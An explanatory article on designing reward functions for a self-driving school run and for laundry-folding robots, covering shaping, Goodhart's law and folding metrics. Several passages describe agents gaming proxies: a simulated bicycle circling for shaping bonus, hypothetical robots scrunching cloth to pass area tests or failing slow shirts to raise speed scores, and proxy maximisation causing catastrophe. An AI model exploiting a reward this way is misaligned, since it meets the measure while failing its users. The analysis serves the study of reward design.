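# Specifying reward functions for real-world tasks: why "folded clothes" and "safe arrival" resist precise definition

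## What has to be decided before an agent can learn a task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. For chess or an Atari game, the designer can base this rule on the game's own result or score. Most useful tasks have no built-in result or score, and people state them in words, such as "fold the laundry", "get the children to school", "drive safely" or "keep the customers happy". Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the objective of such tasks as available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants them done. Whoever turns the words into a reward function makes many decisions, some of them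 unknowingly.

### How the number adds up

At any moment the agent is in some state, s. It takes an action, a, and arrives in a next state, s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives that step a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, and one run of the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, τ, which is the full sequence of states and actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards:

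G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … up to the last step.

Traffic and weather vary, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. The policy's score is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], the average of G over the trajectories that π might produce. Training searches for a policy with a high J. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward t steps after the start by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

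For some reward functions, J has a plain meaning. Knox gives two examples in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, J is the probability of winning, and if it is −1 for every step until the goal, J is the negative of the average time to the goal. There is some dispute about which goals can be expressed as rewards. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, proposes a "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, proves that rewards that depend on only one step at a time can express many tasks but not all of them.

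J does not require the agent to learn. Knox and colleagues describe how the same quantity appears in other fields. Researchers in motion planning and control theory call it cost and minimise it, those in utility theory call it expected utility, and those in evolutionary computing use a closely related quantity called fitness. Several attempts to express an everyday objective as a number, including school-bus routing, involve no learning agent. A program that plans bus routes may never learn from experience, but it still searches for the plan with the lowest cost, and someone has to define that cost.

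### Five decisions in one school run

Suppose a self-driving car's only job is to bring one child to school. It receives a reward of 1 if the child is at the gate by 8:30 and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of arriving on time. Even this simple reward requires the designer to decide what to measure, what threshold counts as success, how to weigh different measures against each other, when the attempt ends, and whose interests count.

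In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that the designer list every objective that comes to mind and ask why each one matters until the answers stop changing. "Avoid traffic" turns out to be about saving time, and "drive safely, drive smoothly" becomes fewer collisions and less discomfort for the passenger. The designer then needs a way to measure each objective. Time is easy to measure as trip duration in seconds. For collisions, they give the example of peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a car that rolls slowly over a cyclist's foot has a very low peak acceleration. The agent's sensors also limit what it can measure. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator, list the objectives people may have, and keep those that the agent's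 observations can measure. If a car taking a child to school has a satellite receiver and a clock but no camera in the cabin, those objectives will not include avoiding the child's distress.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for driving a child to the school gate by 8:30. The deadline is precise, but arriving two seconds late earns nothing, while arriving at 8:05 earns the same as arriving at 8:29, even though a child dropped off at 8:05 may stand in the rain for twenty-five minutes. The designer also has to decide whether "at the gate" means that the car has stopped within ten metres of it, that the child has got out, or that the child has gone through. Lowering the reward gradually from 1 at 8:25 to 0 at 8:45 would avoid the sudden drop at 8:30, but the designer would then have to justify the rate of decrease.

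When a reward combines more than one measure, the designer has to decide how much each counts. Suppose that over a hundred mornings a careful policy arrives on time 95 times and never crashes, while a hurried one arrives on time 97 times, is late twice and crashes once. A rule that gives 1 for arriving by 8:30 and 0 otherwise scores them 0.95 and 0.97, so training would favor the hurried policy. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 for a crash, the three outcomes are ranked correctly, with punctual at 1, late at 0 and crashed at −1, but the hurried policy still scores higher, by 0.96 to 0.95. The careful policy scores higher only if the penalty is above 2. The penalty sets how many extra punctual mornings make up for one crash, and a parent who can easily rank the three outcomes may have no idea what that number should be.

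The rule for when an attempt ends can change which behaviour the reward favours. Under the 8:30 rule, a car that is still across town at 8:29 will get 0, so arriving at 8:40 scores the same as never arriving. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by subtracting 1 for every minute on the road, and a crash also ends the attempt. A crash after two minutes then scores −2, which is better than the −20 for a safe arrival after twenty. Adding 1 per minute instead creates the opposite problem, because, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns, repeated bonuses at every step can favour longer attempts and delay the ending. According to Knox, adding the same constant to every reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but drives to school vary in length.

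The school car's rule reflects a parent's interests, but a drive affects other people too. Knox and colleagues list the parties to an automated drive, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, and add that the right weight for each may vary by region. Leike and colleagues leave questions about whose preferences an agent should follow outside the scope of their paper, "despite their obvious importance". That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but the school car's designer can't leave those questions open, because a reward function that omits the residents gives their interests zero weight.

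The 8:30 rule also leaves out speeding, the risk to others on the road, fuel, the child's comfort, whether the child has a coat and a lunch, whether an adult is at the gate, and how late a late arrival is. Knox and colleagues repeat a 2016 warning by Amodei and co-authors that omitting an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) formally defines an objective as underspecified for a desired behaviour if some other behaviour is also optimal under it. The school rule is badly underspecified by this definition, since it treats every drive that is certain to arrive by 8:30 as equally good. An objective can also be overspecified, with more detail than it needs, which may rule out good solutions the designer had not thought of.

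Rani and colleagues tested whether people specify tasks better with plain goals than with numerical rewards. They asked people without AI expertise to write an objective that would produce an intended behaviour. The participants strongly preferred goals, but they specified rewards about as correctly. However, the tasks were simple and the intended behaviour was fixed beforehand, whereas nobody has fully worked out the intended behaviour for a real school run.

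### Measures and what they stand for

Replacing "got to school" with a position and a clock time is an operationalisation, which means substituting something an instrument can register for a concept. The idea owes much to the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose high-pressure experiments at Harvard went beyond the range of any existing gauge, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his answer of 1927, that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". He considered length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light to be strictly two concepts, which could share a name as long as their results agreed where both methods applied. He later conceded that the 1927 statement went too far when taken out of context.

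Taken literally, the doctrine implies that the school rule cannot be wrong. If getting the child to school just means being at the gate by 8:30, a car that scores 1 has succeeded, and a parent's complaint about the ride has no bearing on that. We can meaningfully ask whether a measure is good only if the concept means more than the measurement, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies.

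Psychologists faced that question early. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger in measurable terms as the time since the last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, objected that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues cannot accept the hours as equivalent, because they leave out, among other things, how much energy the animal has spent. They used the term construct validity for cases where no single criterion fully defines the quality of interest, so the investigator has to collect several kinds of evidence. For example, a test of proneness to anxiety should agree to some degree with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, and it should not track social class. For the school rule, the corresponding check would be whether, on mornings that score 1, the teacher also marks the child present,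 the child is calm and the parent would use the car again.

Such checks sometimes favor the measure. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, then came to trust it over touch because it was much more regular. A clock is likewise more reliable than a flustered parent's sense of lateness. More often, the measure is at fault. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) traces many of the harms discussed in the literature on fairness in computing to mismatches between a concept such as "teacher effectiveness" and the quantity used to measure it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, separates the stages at which a mismatch can arise: a loose background concept, an explicit version of it, an instrument, and the resulting measurements. In the school run these would be "on time", "through the gate by 8:30", the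 satellite receiver, and the 1 or 0. A wrong 1 can come from a faulty receiver or a badly chosen definition, which need different fixes.

### When the measure becomes the target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It may be accurate as long as nobody is trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the point its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where marks go with understanding until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

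An agent trained on a proxy reward can first improve on the true objective and then get worse. Early in training, the school car becomes more punctual by learning the streets. Once it has found the best route, further gains come from speeding and braking late. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. The behaviours open to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction across it. Moving in the proxy's direction usually also improves the true objective until the path meets a face and has to turn. After that, the proxy may keep improving while the true objective gets worse. In their experiments on small simulated worlds, true performance dropped in this way in 19.3% of cases. That percentage does not carry over to real tasks, because the proxies were random blends of the true reward with another random one, which is not how designers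 choose rewards. The experiments do show that the drop is common but not inevitable.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which optimising a proxy stays useful if extreme scores mostly reflect extreme success, but becomes useless or harmful as extreme measurement errors come to dominate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, that a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophic damage by maximising the same crude proxy that can improve on present performance when the agent is limited enough. So a reward function's success with a weak optimiser gives little assurance that it will work well with a strong one.

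### Hints for the learner

The school rule also makes learning difficult at the start of training, because a car that turns at random almost never reaches the school, so nearly every attempt returns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers commonly respond with reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that they think leads to success, such as a small bonus for every street nearer the school. Knox and colleagues advise designers to write down the shaping reward separately from the true reward, which measures the outcome, because an optimiser given only their sum can increase the shaping reward while doing worse on the outcome.

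In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with a numerical example. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so moving back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no discount and no time limit, the total eventually exceeds any reward for reaching the goal.

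Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the difference:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the school car, Φ might be the negative of the remaining road distance. Moving closer then earns a bonus, and moving away loses it. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before anyone added hints. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T is the state after the last of T steps. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in every state that ends an attempt, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's choices don't affect this term, so from any given start every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the best policy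 stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other bonus for moving between states may change which policy is best.

The guarantee concerns which policy is best in the end, and learning that policy can still be slow or dangerous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with a limited view to cross small grids, some of which contained lava that ended the attempt. With a naive bonus that rewarded progress and did not penalize retreat, none of 20 runs learned the task. On the lava grids, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance did not clearly speed it up and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. What helps explain the deaths is that potentials are negative during the attempt and jump to 0 when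 it ends. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore brought a bonus of about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the full attempt the bonuses even out and lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the bonus it has just received. A crash that ends the drive to school would bring a bonus in the same way.

Safe shaping also preserves any flaws in the true reward. Under the 8:30 rule, the hurried policy scores 0.02 higher than the careful one, and adding any potential that is set to zero at the end leaves that gap unchanged.

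## Folded laundry defined by shape and distance

No instrument measures whether a shirt is folded, and a person who asks for a folded shirt rarely says whether to fold it in half or in thirds, where the sleeves should go or how many wrinkles are acceptable. Researchers who train folding robots still have to judge thousands of attempts, so they rely on quantities they can get from a camera or a simulator, such as areas and distances between points. They often use the same quantity both to rank finished systems and to train them, either as the reward or as the criterion for choosing which attempts the robot learns from. A sloppy fold that passes by luck barely affects a ranking, but a robot that trains on the same test will learn to produce more folds like it.

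### Comparing a fold with a target

One approach is to pick a finished fold as the target and measure how far the robot's result departs from it. With an overhead camera, the easiest thing to compare is the outline. Software separates the cloth from the table, which leaves a silhouette, M, and lays it over the silhouette of the target, M*. The score is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, which researchers call intersection over union, or IoU:

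IoU = area(M ∩ M*) / area(M ∪ M*)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the two outlines coincide and 0 when the shapes do not overlap. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (Zhou, Luan and colleagues, 2025) took the target silhouette from a human demonstration and counted a robot's fold as a success if the IoU exceeded 0.8. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with long-sleeved tops, 14 of 15 with trousers and 11 of 15 with skirts.

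Suppose the target is a rectangle of 20 by 30 centimetres, and the robot matches it exactly except for a 10-by-12-centimetre piece of sleeve that sticks out at the side. The sleeve raises the combined area from 600 to 720 square centimetres, so the IoU is 0.83 and the shirt passes. A flawless fold shifted 4 centimetres along its longer side scores 26/34, or 0.76, and fails. The misplacement is easy to correct for. *Learning Fabric Manipulation in the Real World with Human Videos* (Lee, Abou-Chakra and colleagues, 2022) shifts and rotates the silhouette to its best match before computing the overlap. The sleeve is harder to rule out, because a tidy fold that is 10% too long and 10% too wide also scores 0.83, and a threshold strict enough to exclude the sleeve would exclude that fold too.

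A silhouette also doesn't show what lies inside it. If the robot pushes both sleeves into a tangle on the shirt's chest and then folds the lower half up over them, the camera above records a clean rectangle of the right size and the IoU is close to 1, even though the tangled sleeves will crease the shirt. In *Learning Arbitrary-Goal Fabric Folding with One Hour of Real Robot Experience*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2020) judged by eye whether a fold looked like the target image and used IoU as a rough indicator of progress. They didn't use IoU to decide whether a fold had succeeded, partly because cloth hides parts of itself and a flat image loses its three-dimensional shape.

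The 2022 study by Lee and colleagues reports both overlap and success judged by eye, so the two can be compared. The task was to fold a square cloth twice into a triangle, starting from one of three crumpled arrangements. People's folds averaged an IoU of 0.873. A simple comparison policy averaged 0.752 from one arrangement and succeeded in two of five attempts. From another it averaged 0.776 and never succeeded, so the higher overlap went with the worse result. Five attempts are very few, and the overlap figures come from the best moment of each attempt, which may not be its end. Still, a failed fold can evidently score within about 0.1 of the human average, and the 0.8 mark that Zhou and colleagues later chose for other garments lies in that gap.

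In a simulator the hidden layers are no longer hidden. The simulated cloth is a grid of particles, and the program knows where every one of them is. For their simulated trials, Zhou and colleagues averaged the distance between each particle's position, pᵢ, and its position in the target fold, pᵢ*:

D = (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ*‖

An attempt succeeds if D is below 0.03 in the simulator's units. A tangled sleeve inside the bundle now correctly raises D, but because D is an average, it can hide a local fault. If nine tenths of the particles are exactly in place and the remaining tenth, which make up one cuff, lie 0.25 away, D is 0.025 and the shirt passes. Each particle also has its own target position, so a square towel folded neatly from the opposite corner fails even though it looks the same in the cupboard. Nobody can measure particle positions on real cloth, so "folded" has different meanings in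 the simulated and real halves of the study, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DexGarmentLab*, use a looser kind of target. Their simulated robot starts with a flat top, on which a trained network locates the collar, the hem and a point on each sleeve. From these points the program constructs a rectangle, T, that the finished fold should occupy, and the attempt succeeds if enough of the garment lies inside:

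area(M ∩ T) / area(M) > 0.85

The threshold is also 85% for trousers but 80% for dresses, so a result with 82% of its area in the rectangle counts as folded if it is a dress and unfolded if it is a shirt. The formula resembles IoU but divides by the garment's own area alone, so a shirt scrunched into a ball in the middle of the rectangle scores a perfect 1. If the ball covers 200 square centimetres of a 600-square-centimetre target, its IoU is 0.33. Wang and colleagues' policies learned by imitating recorded folds and had no incentive to scrunch anything, but an agent rewarded with this ratio would, because bunching cloth up is much easier than folding it. The researchers acknowledge that a garment's final state is sometimes hard to judge, and they save images and videos so that people can check doubtful cases.

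Designers can also combine several measures, and the robot then learns to improve the ones they include. Zhou and colleagues' robot has to spread a garment out before folding it, and its reward for spreading is a weighted sum: 0.2 for the share of the garment's full area that is visible, 0.4 for overlap with a standard flat outline, and 0.4 for how close points such as the shoulders are to their proper places. When the researchers removed the overlap term and retrained the robot, the visible area barely changed, from 91.1% to 90.3%, but the overlap fell from 79.3% to 72.2%, so the garment was about as flat but less closely aligned with the standard position. They chose the weights by trying five combinations and comparing the results on the same three measures, which could not test whether those measures were the right ones for someone who wants a folded shirt.

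### Points that must meet and points that must stay apart

The LeHome Challenge 2026, a robotics competition, avoided full templates by checking a handful of points on each garment. Ilia Larchenko won its online round and describes the rules and his own system in a report, Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*. A simulated robot with two arms had to fold a single garment that lay flat on a table. The garment was a long-sleeved top, a short-sleeved top, a pair of long trousers or a pair of shorts, and the robot had to work out which. The organisers marked points on every garment and specified pairs of them. Some pairs, such as the two sleeves, had to end up closer together than a threshold, and others had to stay further apart than one. For each pair, the success checker computes a ratio:

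dᵢ = distance between the two points / threshold for that pair

Pairs that should meet must have dᵢ ≤ 1, and pairs that should stay apart must have dᵢ ≥ 1. Tops have five such conditions, while long trousers and shorts have four each. An attempt scores 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Minimum distances matter as much as maximum ones. A shirt scrunched into a ball would pass a test that only required certain pairs of points to be close together, because all its points are close together. Requiring the two shoulders, for example, to stay apart rules out the ball, but somebody then has to choose another threshold.

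If a shirt that meets every other condition scores 1 when its sleeves are within 5 centimetres of each other (an invented figure) and 0 otherwise, shirts with gaps of 4.95 and 2 centimetres both score 1, although the difference is visible from across the room. A third shirt with a gap of 5.05 centimetres scores 0, although its gap is only one millimetre wider than the first shirt's and nobody could tell the two apart without a ruler.

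Sixty-two teams entered. Larchenko's policy won with a success rate of 79.63% (637 of 800 attempts), 6.1 percentage points ahead of the second team. It did best on shorts, at 93.5%, and worst on short-sleeved tops, at 70.0%, which have small sleeves and tight tolerances. Some failures occurred because the simulator's simplified physics let the grasp slip. In others, as with the third shirt, the garment looked almost correct but one distance was on the wrong side of its threshold. The success rate therefore understates how many garments a person would have accepted.

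It may also overstate it, because the conditions do not constrain the cloth between the points. A top can have its sleeves and corners in the right places and still have a thick ridge across the front. Conversely, even a shirt carefully rolled for a suitcase would probably fail. The simulator offered a graded reward for the "niceness" of the final arrangement, but it did not count towards the ranking, and Larchenko did not use it.

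The test also depends on how the garment is classified, because each type has its own conditions. Larchenko recalls one real pair of trousers that looked like shorts even to him but officially required the fold for long trousers. In one of two attempts, his policy treated them as shorts and stopped early. He considers this more a labelling ambiguity than a real failure, but the official category still determined which fold was correct.

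### A reward for half a fold

A pass-or-fail reward causes the same problem early in training for the folding robot as it does for the school car, so Larchenko turned the competition's conditions into intermediate rewards. Reaching a checkpoint partway through the fold earns 0.5, and completing the fold brings the total to 1. Shorts are easy enough to need no checkpoint. For long trousers, he expanded the four official conditions to seven.

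For tops, he gives the first 0.5 of the reward gradually as the most important pair of points comes together. If folding the first sleeve closes 60% of the gap, the robot receives 0.3. The calculation uses the smallest distance reached so far, so moving the sleeve away and back again adds no reward. The simulated bicycle could keep collecting its bonus by riding in circles because that bonus lacked this protection.

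If the attempt fails, the robot loses everything it has received. Larchenko's reason is that a checkpoint can be misleading, because the sleeves may be in the right place while the rest of the shirt is in a state from which success is unlikely. He spreads the loss evenly over the steps that follow the last moment at which the total was at its highest. Suppose a robot reaches the checkpoint, makes no further progress and runs out of time 250 steps later. It loses 0.002 at each of those steps and finishes with 0. Over a whole attempt the rewards therefore sum to exactly 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

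r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = 1 if the fold passes, 0 if it does not

Like the potential-based bonuses for the school car, this scheme does not change which outcomes score best, so it ranks ratios of 0.99 and 0.40 equally, as the success test does.

How much the halfway reward matters depends on how well the robot can predict its own success. Larchenko's method repeatedly trains the robot on moments from past attempts and selects the good moments more often. Each moment has an advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. The standard way to compute it subtracts the reward that a predictor expected for the rest of the attempt. Here that expectation is the predicted chance of success minus whatever the robot has already received. When 0.5 arrives at the checkpoint, the expected remainder falls by 0.5, the two cancel, and only the change in predicted success is left. With a perfect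 predictor this would be harmless, because the change in the chance of success would already contain everything worth knowing. His predictor was imperfect, so he subtracted only half of its estimate. Ignoring a small discount, each step then contributes

δ = 0.5 × reward + 0.5 × change in predicted chance of success.

If a robot folding long trousers reaches the checkpoint and its predicted chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7, that step contributes 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Larchenko chose the factor of one half by judgement because he mistakenly believed he could not compute the best value. He later estimated that the best value ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 across garment types and stages of training.

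To make the robot prefer tight folds to marginal ones, he added a bonus outside the reward. For each successful attempt, he calculated a margin for every condition, 1 − dᵢ for pairs that should meet and dᵢ − 1 for pairs that should stay apart, and took the smallest. The shirt with a ratio of 0.99 has a margin of 0.01. The shirt with a ratio of 0.40 has a margin of 0.60 on that pair, but its overall margin would be only 0.01 if its hem passed by that amount. For each garment, the fifth of successes with the largest margins received an extra 0.3 of advantage at every step. Since the chance of selecting a moment for training grows exponentially with its advantage, the bonus made those moments about 35% more likely to be selected, up to a cap.

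This partly fixes the flaw by rewarding the robot for bringing the sleeves closer than the rules require, but "tight" is relative to the robot's own record. If all its successes with a certain top are poor, the best fifth still receive the bonus. Tightness is also measured using the same few points as the success test, so the ridge across the front is still not penalized. Larchenko built the system under time pressure and did not test its parts separately, so how much any of this contributed to the win is unknown. He calls the final formula over-engineered and describes the choice of reward as partly an art.

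The competition's organisers changed the criteria when the best eight teams met in Vienna in June 2026 to fold real garments. A jury gave points for partial success, such as folding one sleeve. The total reflected the quality of each step as well as the success rate, and garments the teams had not seen before earned a 50% bonus. Larchenko came second with 865 of a possible 1,080 points, behind a team that had placed sixth in the simulation. The robots, the cloth and the training had all changed along with the scoring, so the new ranking does not show that the jury valued something the point test had missed. Larchenko could not use his reward on the real robot because it needed exact distances between points on the cloth, which only the simulator provided. He went back to imitation, with human corrections whenever the policy began to fail.

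### Scoring neatness without a template

All the tests so far assume that the designer knows in advance which fold is correct. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ClothDojo*, a simulation platform for flattening and folding clothes, drop that assumption. They ask for a compact, flat, rectangular bundle with little material sticking out, and prescribe neither its proportions nor where the creases should be. Their score, Q, is a weighted sum of five measurements:

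- how much the garment's area has shrunk
- how flat the bundle is overall
- how close its top surface is to a rectangle
- how far the layers of material overlap in three dimensions
- how close the bundle lies to the table

A shirt folded in thirds can now score as high as one folded in half. The overlap of layers also reflects how the cloth is arranged inside the bundle, which an outline doesn't show.

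The researchers fitted the five weights to best separate examples of good results from bad ones. The good examples were the end states of expert demonstrations and of failed attempts that a person had taken over and completed, and the bad ones were robot attempts that had stopped unfinished. On garments left out of the fitting, the score reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, the average of the shares of good and bad results it classified correctly. An attempt succeeds if Q stays at or above 0.142 for three seconds. The wait excludes bundles that spring open when the robot lets go, whereas Larchenko ended his training attempts as soon as the conditions held.

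Fitting the weights to examples moves the designer's judgement into the choice of examples. Huang and colleagues contrast finished folds with unfinished ones, so the weights reflect the difference between done and not done. They don't necessarily reflect the difference between neat and sloppy, since a completed but careless fold resembles the good examples in most of the five respects. The pass mark of 0.142 is consistent with this. It is far below the average Q of both the expert results that pass (1.037) and the successful attempts of the researchers' best folding policy (0.825). (Q has no natural zero, so these numbers don't mean that a barely passing fold is a seventh as good as an expert's.) Because Q is a weighted sum, a fold can also make up for being crooked by being very compact. And because the score ignores where the creases are, a shirt with its collar buried in the middle, which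 would not suit a shop, can score as well as one with its collar on top.

For flattening, Huang and colleagues based the limits on expert results alone, using the median error and the typical spread around it. They measured error by comparing each of 890 expert end states, from 182 garments, with a naturally laid-out copy of the same garment. The average displacement of the cloth may be at most 0.088 of the garment's diagonal, or about 7 centimetres for a garment that measures 80 centimetres corner to corner. Unlike 0.8 or 85%, this threshold is based on what people actually produce. It still depends on how careful those people were and how much of their variation the researchers decided to tolerate.

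The pass mark then shapes what later robots learn. Huang and colleagues used their policy to generate thousands of simulated folds, kept only those that passed, and cut each recording at the moment of success, so the recordings end in less refined states than human demonstrations. A second set of policies, trained on 3,856 of these recordings, still succeeded in 59.0% of folding attempts, compared with 51.9% for policies trained on 750 human demonstrations. The larger number of recordings and garments may account for part of the gain. But Huang and colleagues used the same score to select the training examples and grade the results, so the comparison shows that the robots became better at reaching Q ≥ 0.142, but not whether their folds became neater.

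Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFolDeX*, test real robots on a longer task, in which the robot takes a garment out of a basket, flattens it, folds it and puts it on a stack. They treat neatness as a matter of degree. People grade the final result from 0, for a largely unfolded garment, to 5, for one that approaches careful human folding, and consider its overall shape, compactness, flatness, stability and the alignment of its edges. At least two evaluators have to agree on a grade before it counts. The benchmark then combines neatness with success and speed:

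FoldScore = 35 Q̄ + 35 R + 30 max(0, 1 − t/T_max)

Q̄ is the average neatness, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 (unrelated to ClothDojo's Q). R is the share of attempts that complete the whole task, t is the average time of the successful attempts, and T_max is the time limit.

Which robot ranks best depends on the three weights. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. Separate policies for each garment had the highest average success rate, 82.5%, but the lowest FoldScore, 71.69. A single policy for all four garments succeeded in 72.5% of attempts and had a slightly higher FoldScore, 72.30. A second single policy, trained to cope with delays between deciding and moving, had the highest FoldScore, 75.59. The differences in FoldScore are small, and a single poor result with towels lowered the separate policies' score.

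Liu and colleagues report another policy separately because it started with shirts that were already flat. It succeeded every time, in 41 seconds on average, but most of its folds received grade 1, the lowest grade above zero. Suppose that the formula's time limit is five minutes and that the grades convert evenly, so that grade 1 counts as 0.2. A robot with the same speed and success rate that produces only grade 1 folds then earns 7 points for neatness, 35 for success and 25.9 for speed, or 67.9 in total. A robot that also never fails but produces grade 4 folds and takes four minutes earns 28, 35 and 6, or 69 in total, so three more grades of neatness barely make up for the slower pace. Under these assumptions, each minute saved is worth 6 points, which is almost as much as a grade of neatness and about as much as a rise of 17 percentage points in the success rate.

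Because time is averaged over successes alone, a robot can gain points for speed by failing on the slow shirts. Suppose it folds eight easy shirts in 90 seconds each and two awkward ones in 270 seconds each. Its average is 126 seconds, which earns 17.4 points for speed under the same five-minute limit. If it fails on the awkward shirts instead, it loses 7 points for success, but its average falls to 90 seconds and it gains 3.6 points for speed, recovering about half the loss.

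*UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) also has people score real robots, on tasks that include folding trousers. It reports full success and a progress score from 0 to 100, but no completion time. A parent with school shirts to fold might well prefer the 41-second robot, while a clothes shop would reject its work, but FoldScore applies the same 35, 35 and 30 weighting to both.

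## Folded laundry defined by human judgement

A person looking at a folded shirt notices a protruding sleeve or a ridge across the front without measuring either, so human judgement avoids many of the errors of the geometric tests. But training still requires a number, so someone has to decide what the judges should look for, how to turn their opinions into a reward, and whether to judge only the folded shirt or also how the robot folded it.

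### One label for each attempt

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π∗0.6, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task, a person labels the whole attempt a success or a failure, and the label fixes the reward:

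- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

Everything specific to folding is in the label. This formula does not refer to cloth, and the researchers used it unchanged for making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes.

The penalty of 1 per step makes a fast success score higher than a slow one. Without C, ruining the shirt quickly would score best, as crashing early did for the school car that lost a point per minute. C also determines how much extra time is worth spending to avoid a failure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot loses 1 point per second. A careful policy takes 150 seconds and fails 3 times in 100, and a hurried one takes 100 seconds and fails 7 times in 100. If C is 1,000, the careful policy averages −180 and the hurried one −170. If C is 2,000, they average −210 and −240, so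 the careful policy scores higher. They tie when C is 1,250. Amin and colleagues say only that they chose C so that failed attempts have low values, which allows either ranking.

One label for several minutes of work doesn't show which movements helped. The researchers therefore train a second network to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success, or a very bad value if failure is likely. If the prediction falls from 3,000 steps to 2,900 while the robot takes only 50, those actions have an advantage of 50. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text marker that gives its advantage as positive or negative. In use, it always receives the positive marker. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold for a positive marker so that about 40% of the robot's recorded behaviour qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already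 folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10%. They also marked every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well.

Amin and colleagues used three definitions of success for laundry:

- **T-shirts and shorts:** the robot takes one garment from a basket, flattens it, folds it and stacks it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds.
- **Button-up shirts:** the shirt is correctly folded and on a stack on the table within 500 seconds. The robot trained on 11 kinds of garment, and the researchers chose this one for measurement because it was among the hardest.
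- **One orange T-shirt that starts flat:** the robot folds it correctly, with the collar always facing up, within 200 seconds.

The time limits are exact, but the definitions leave "folded" and "correctly" to the raters, who judged each attempt on several measures of quality. The researchers merged these judgements into one success label but do not give the rule they used. Suppose a rater finds that a shirt has straight edges and is in the right place but is wrinkled. The attempt fails and the robot loses C points if every judgement has to be favourable, but it succeeds if a majority is enough.

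The main performance measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. On button-up shirts, the final model had more than twice the throughput and about half the failure rate of a version that had only imitated demonstrations of the target task in its last stage of training. For T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so the second mainly made the robot faster. The final model succeeded on about 90% or more of attempts at every task except button-up shirts.

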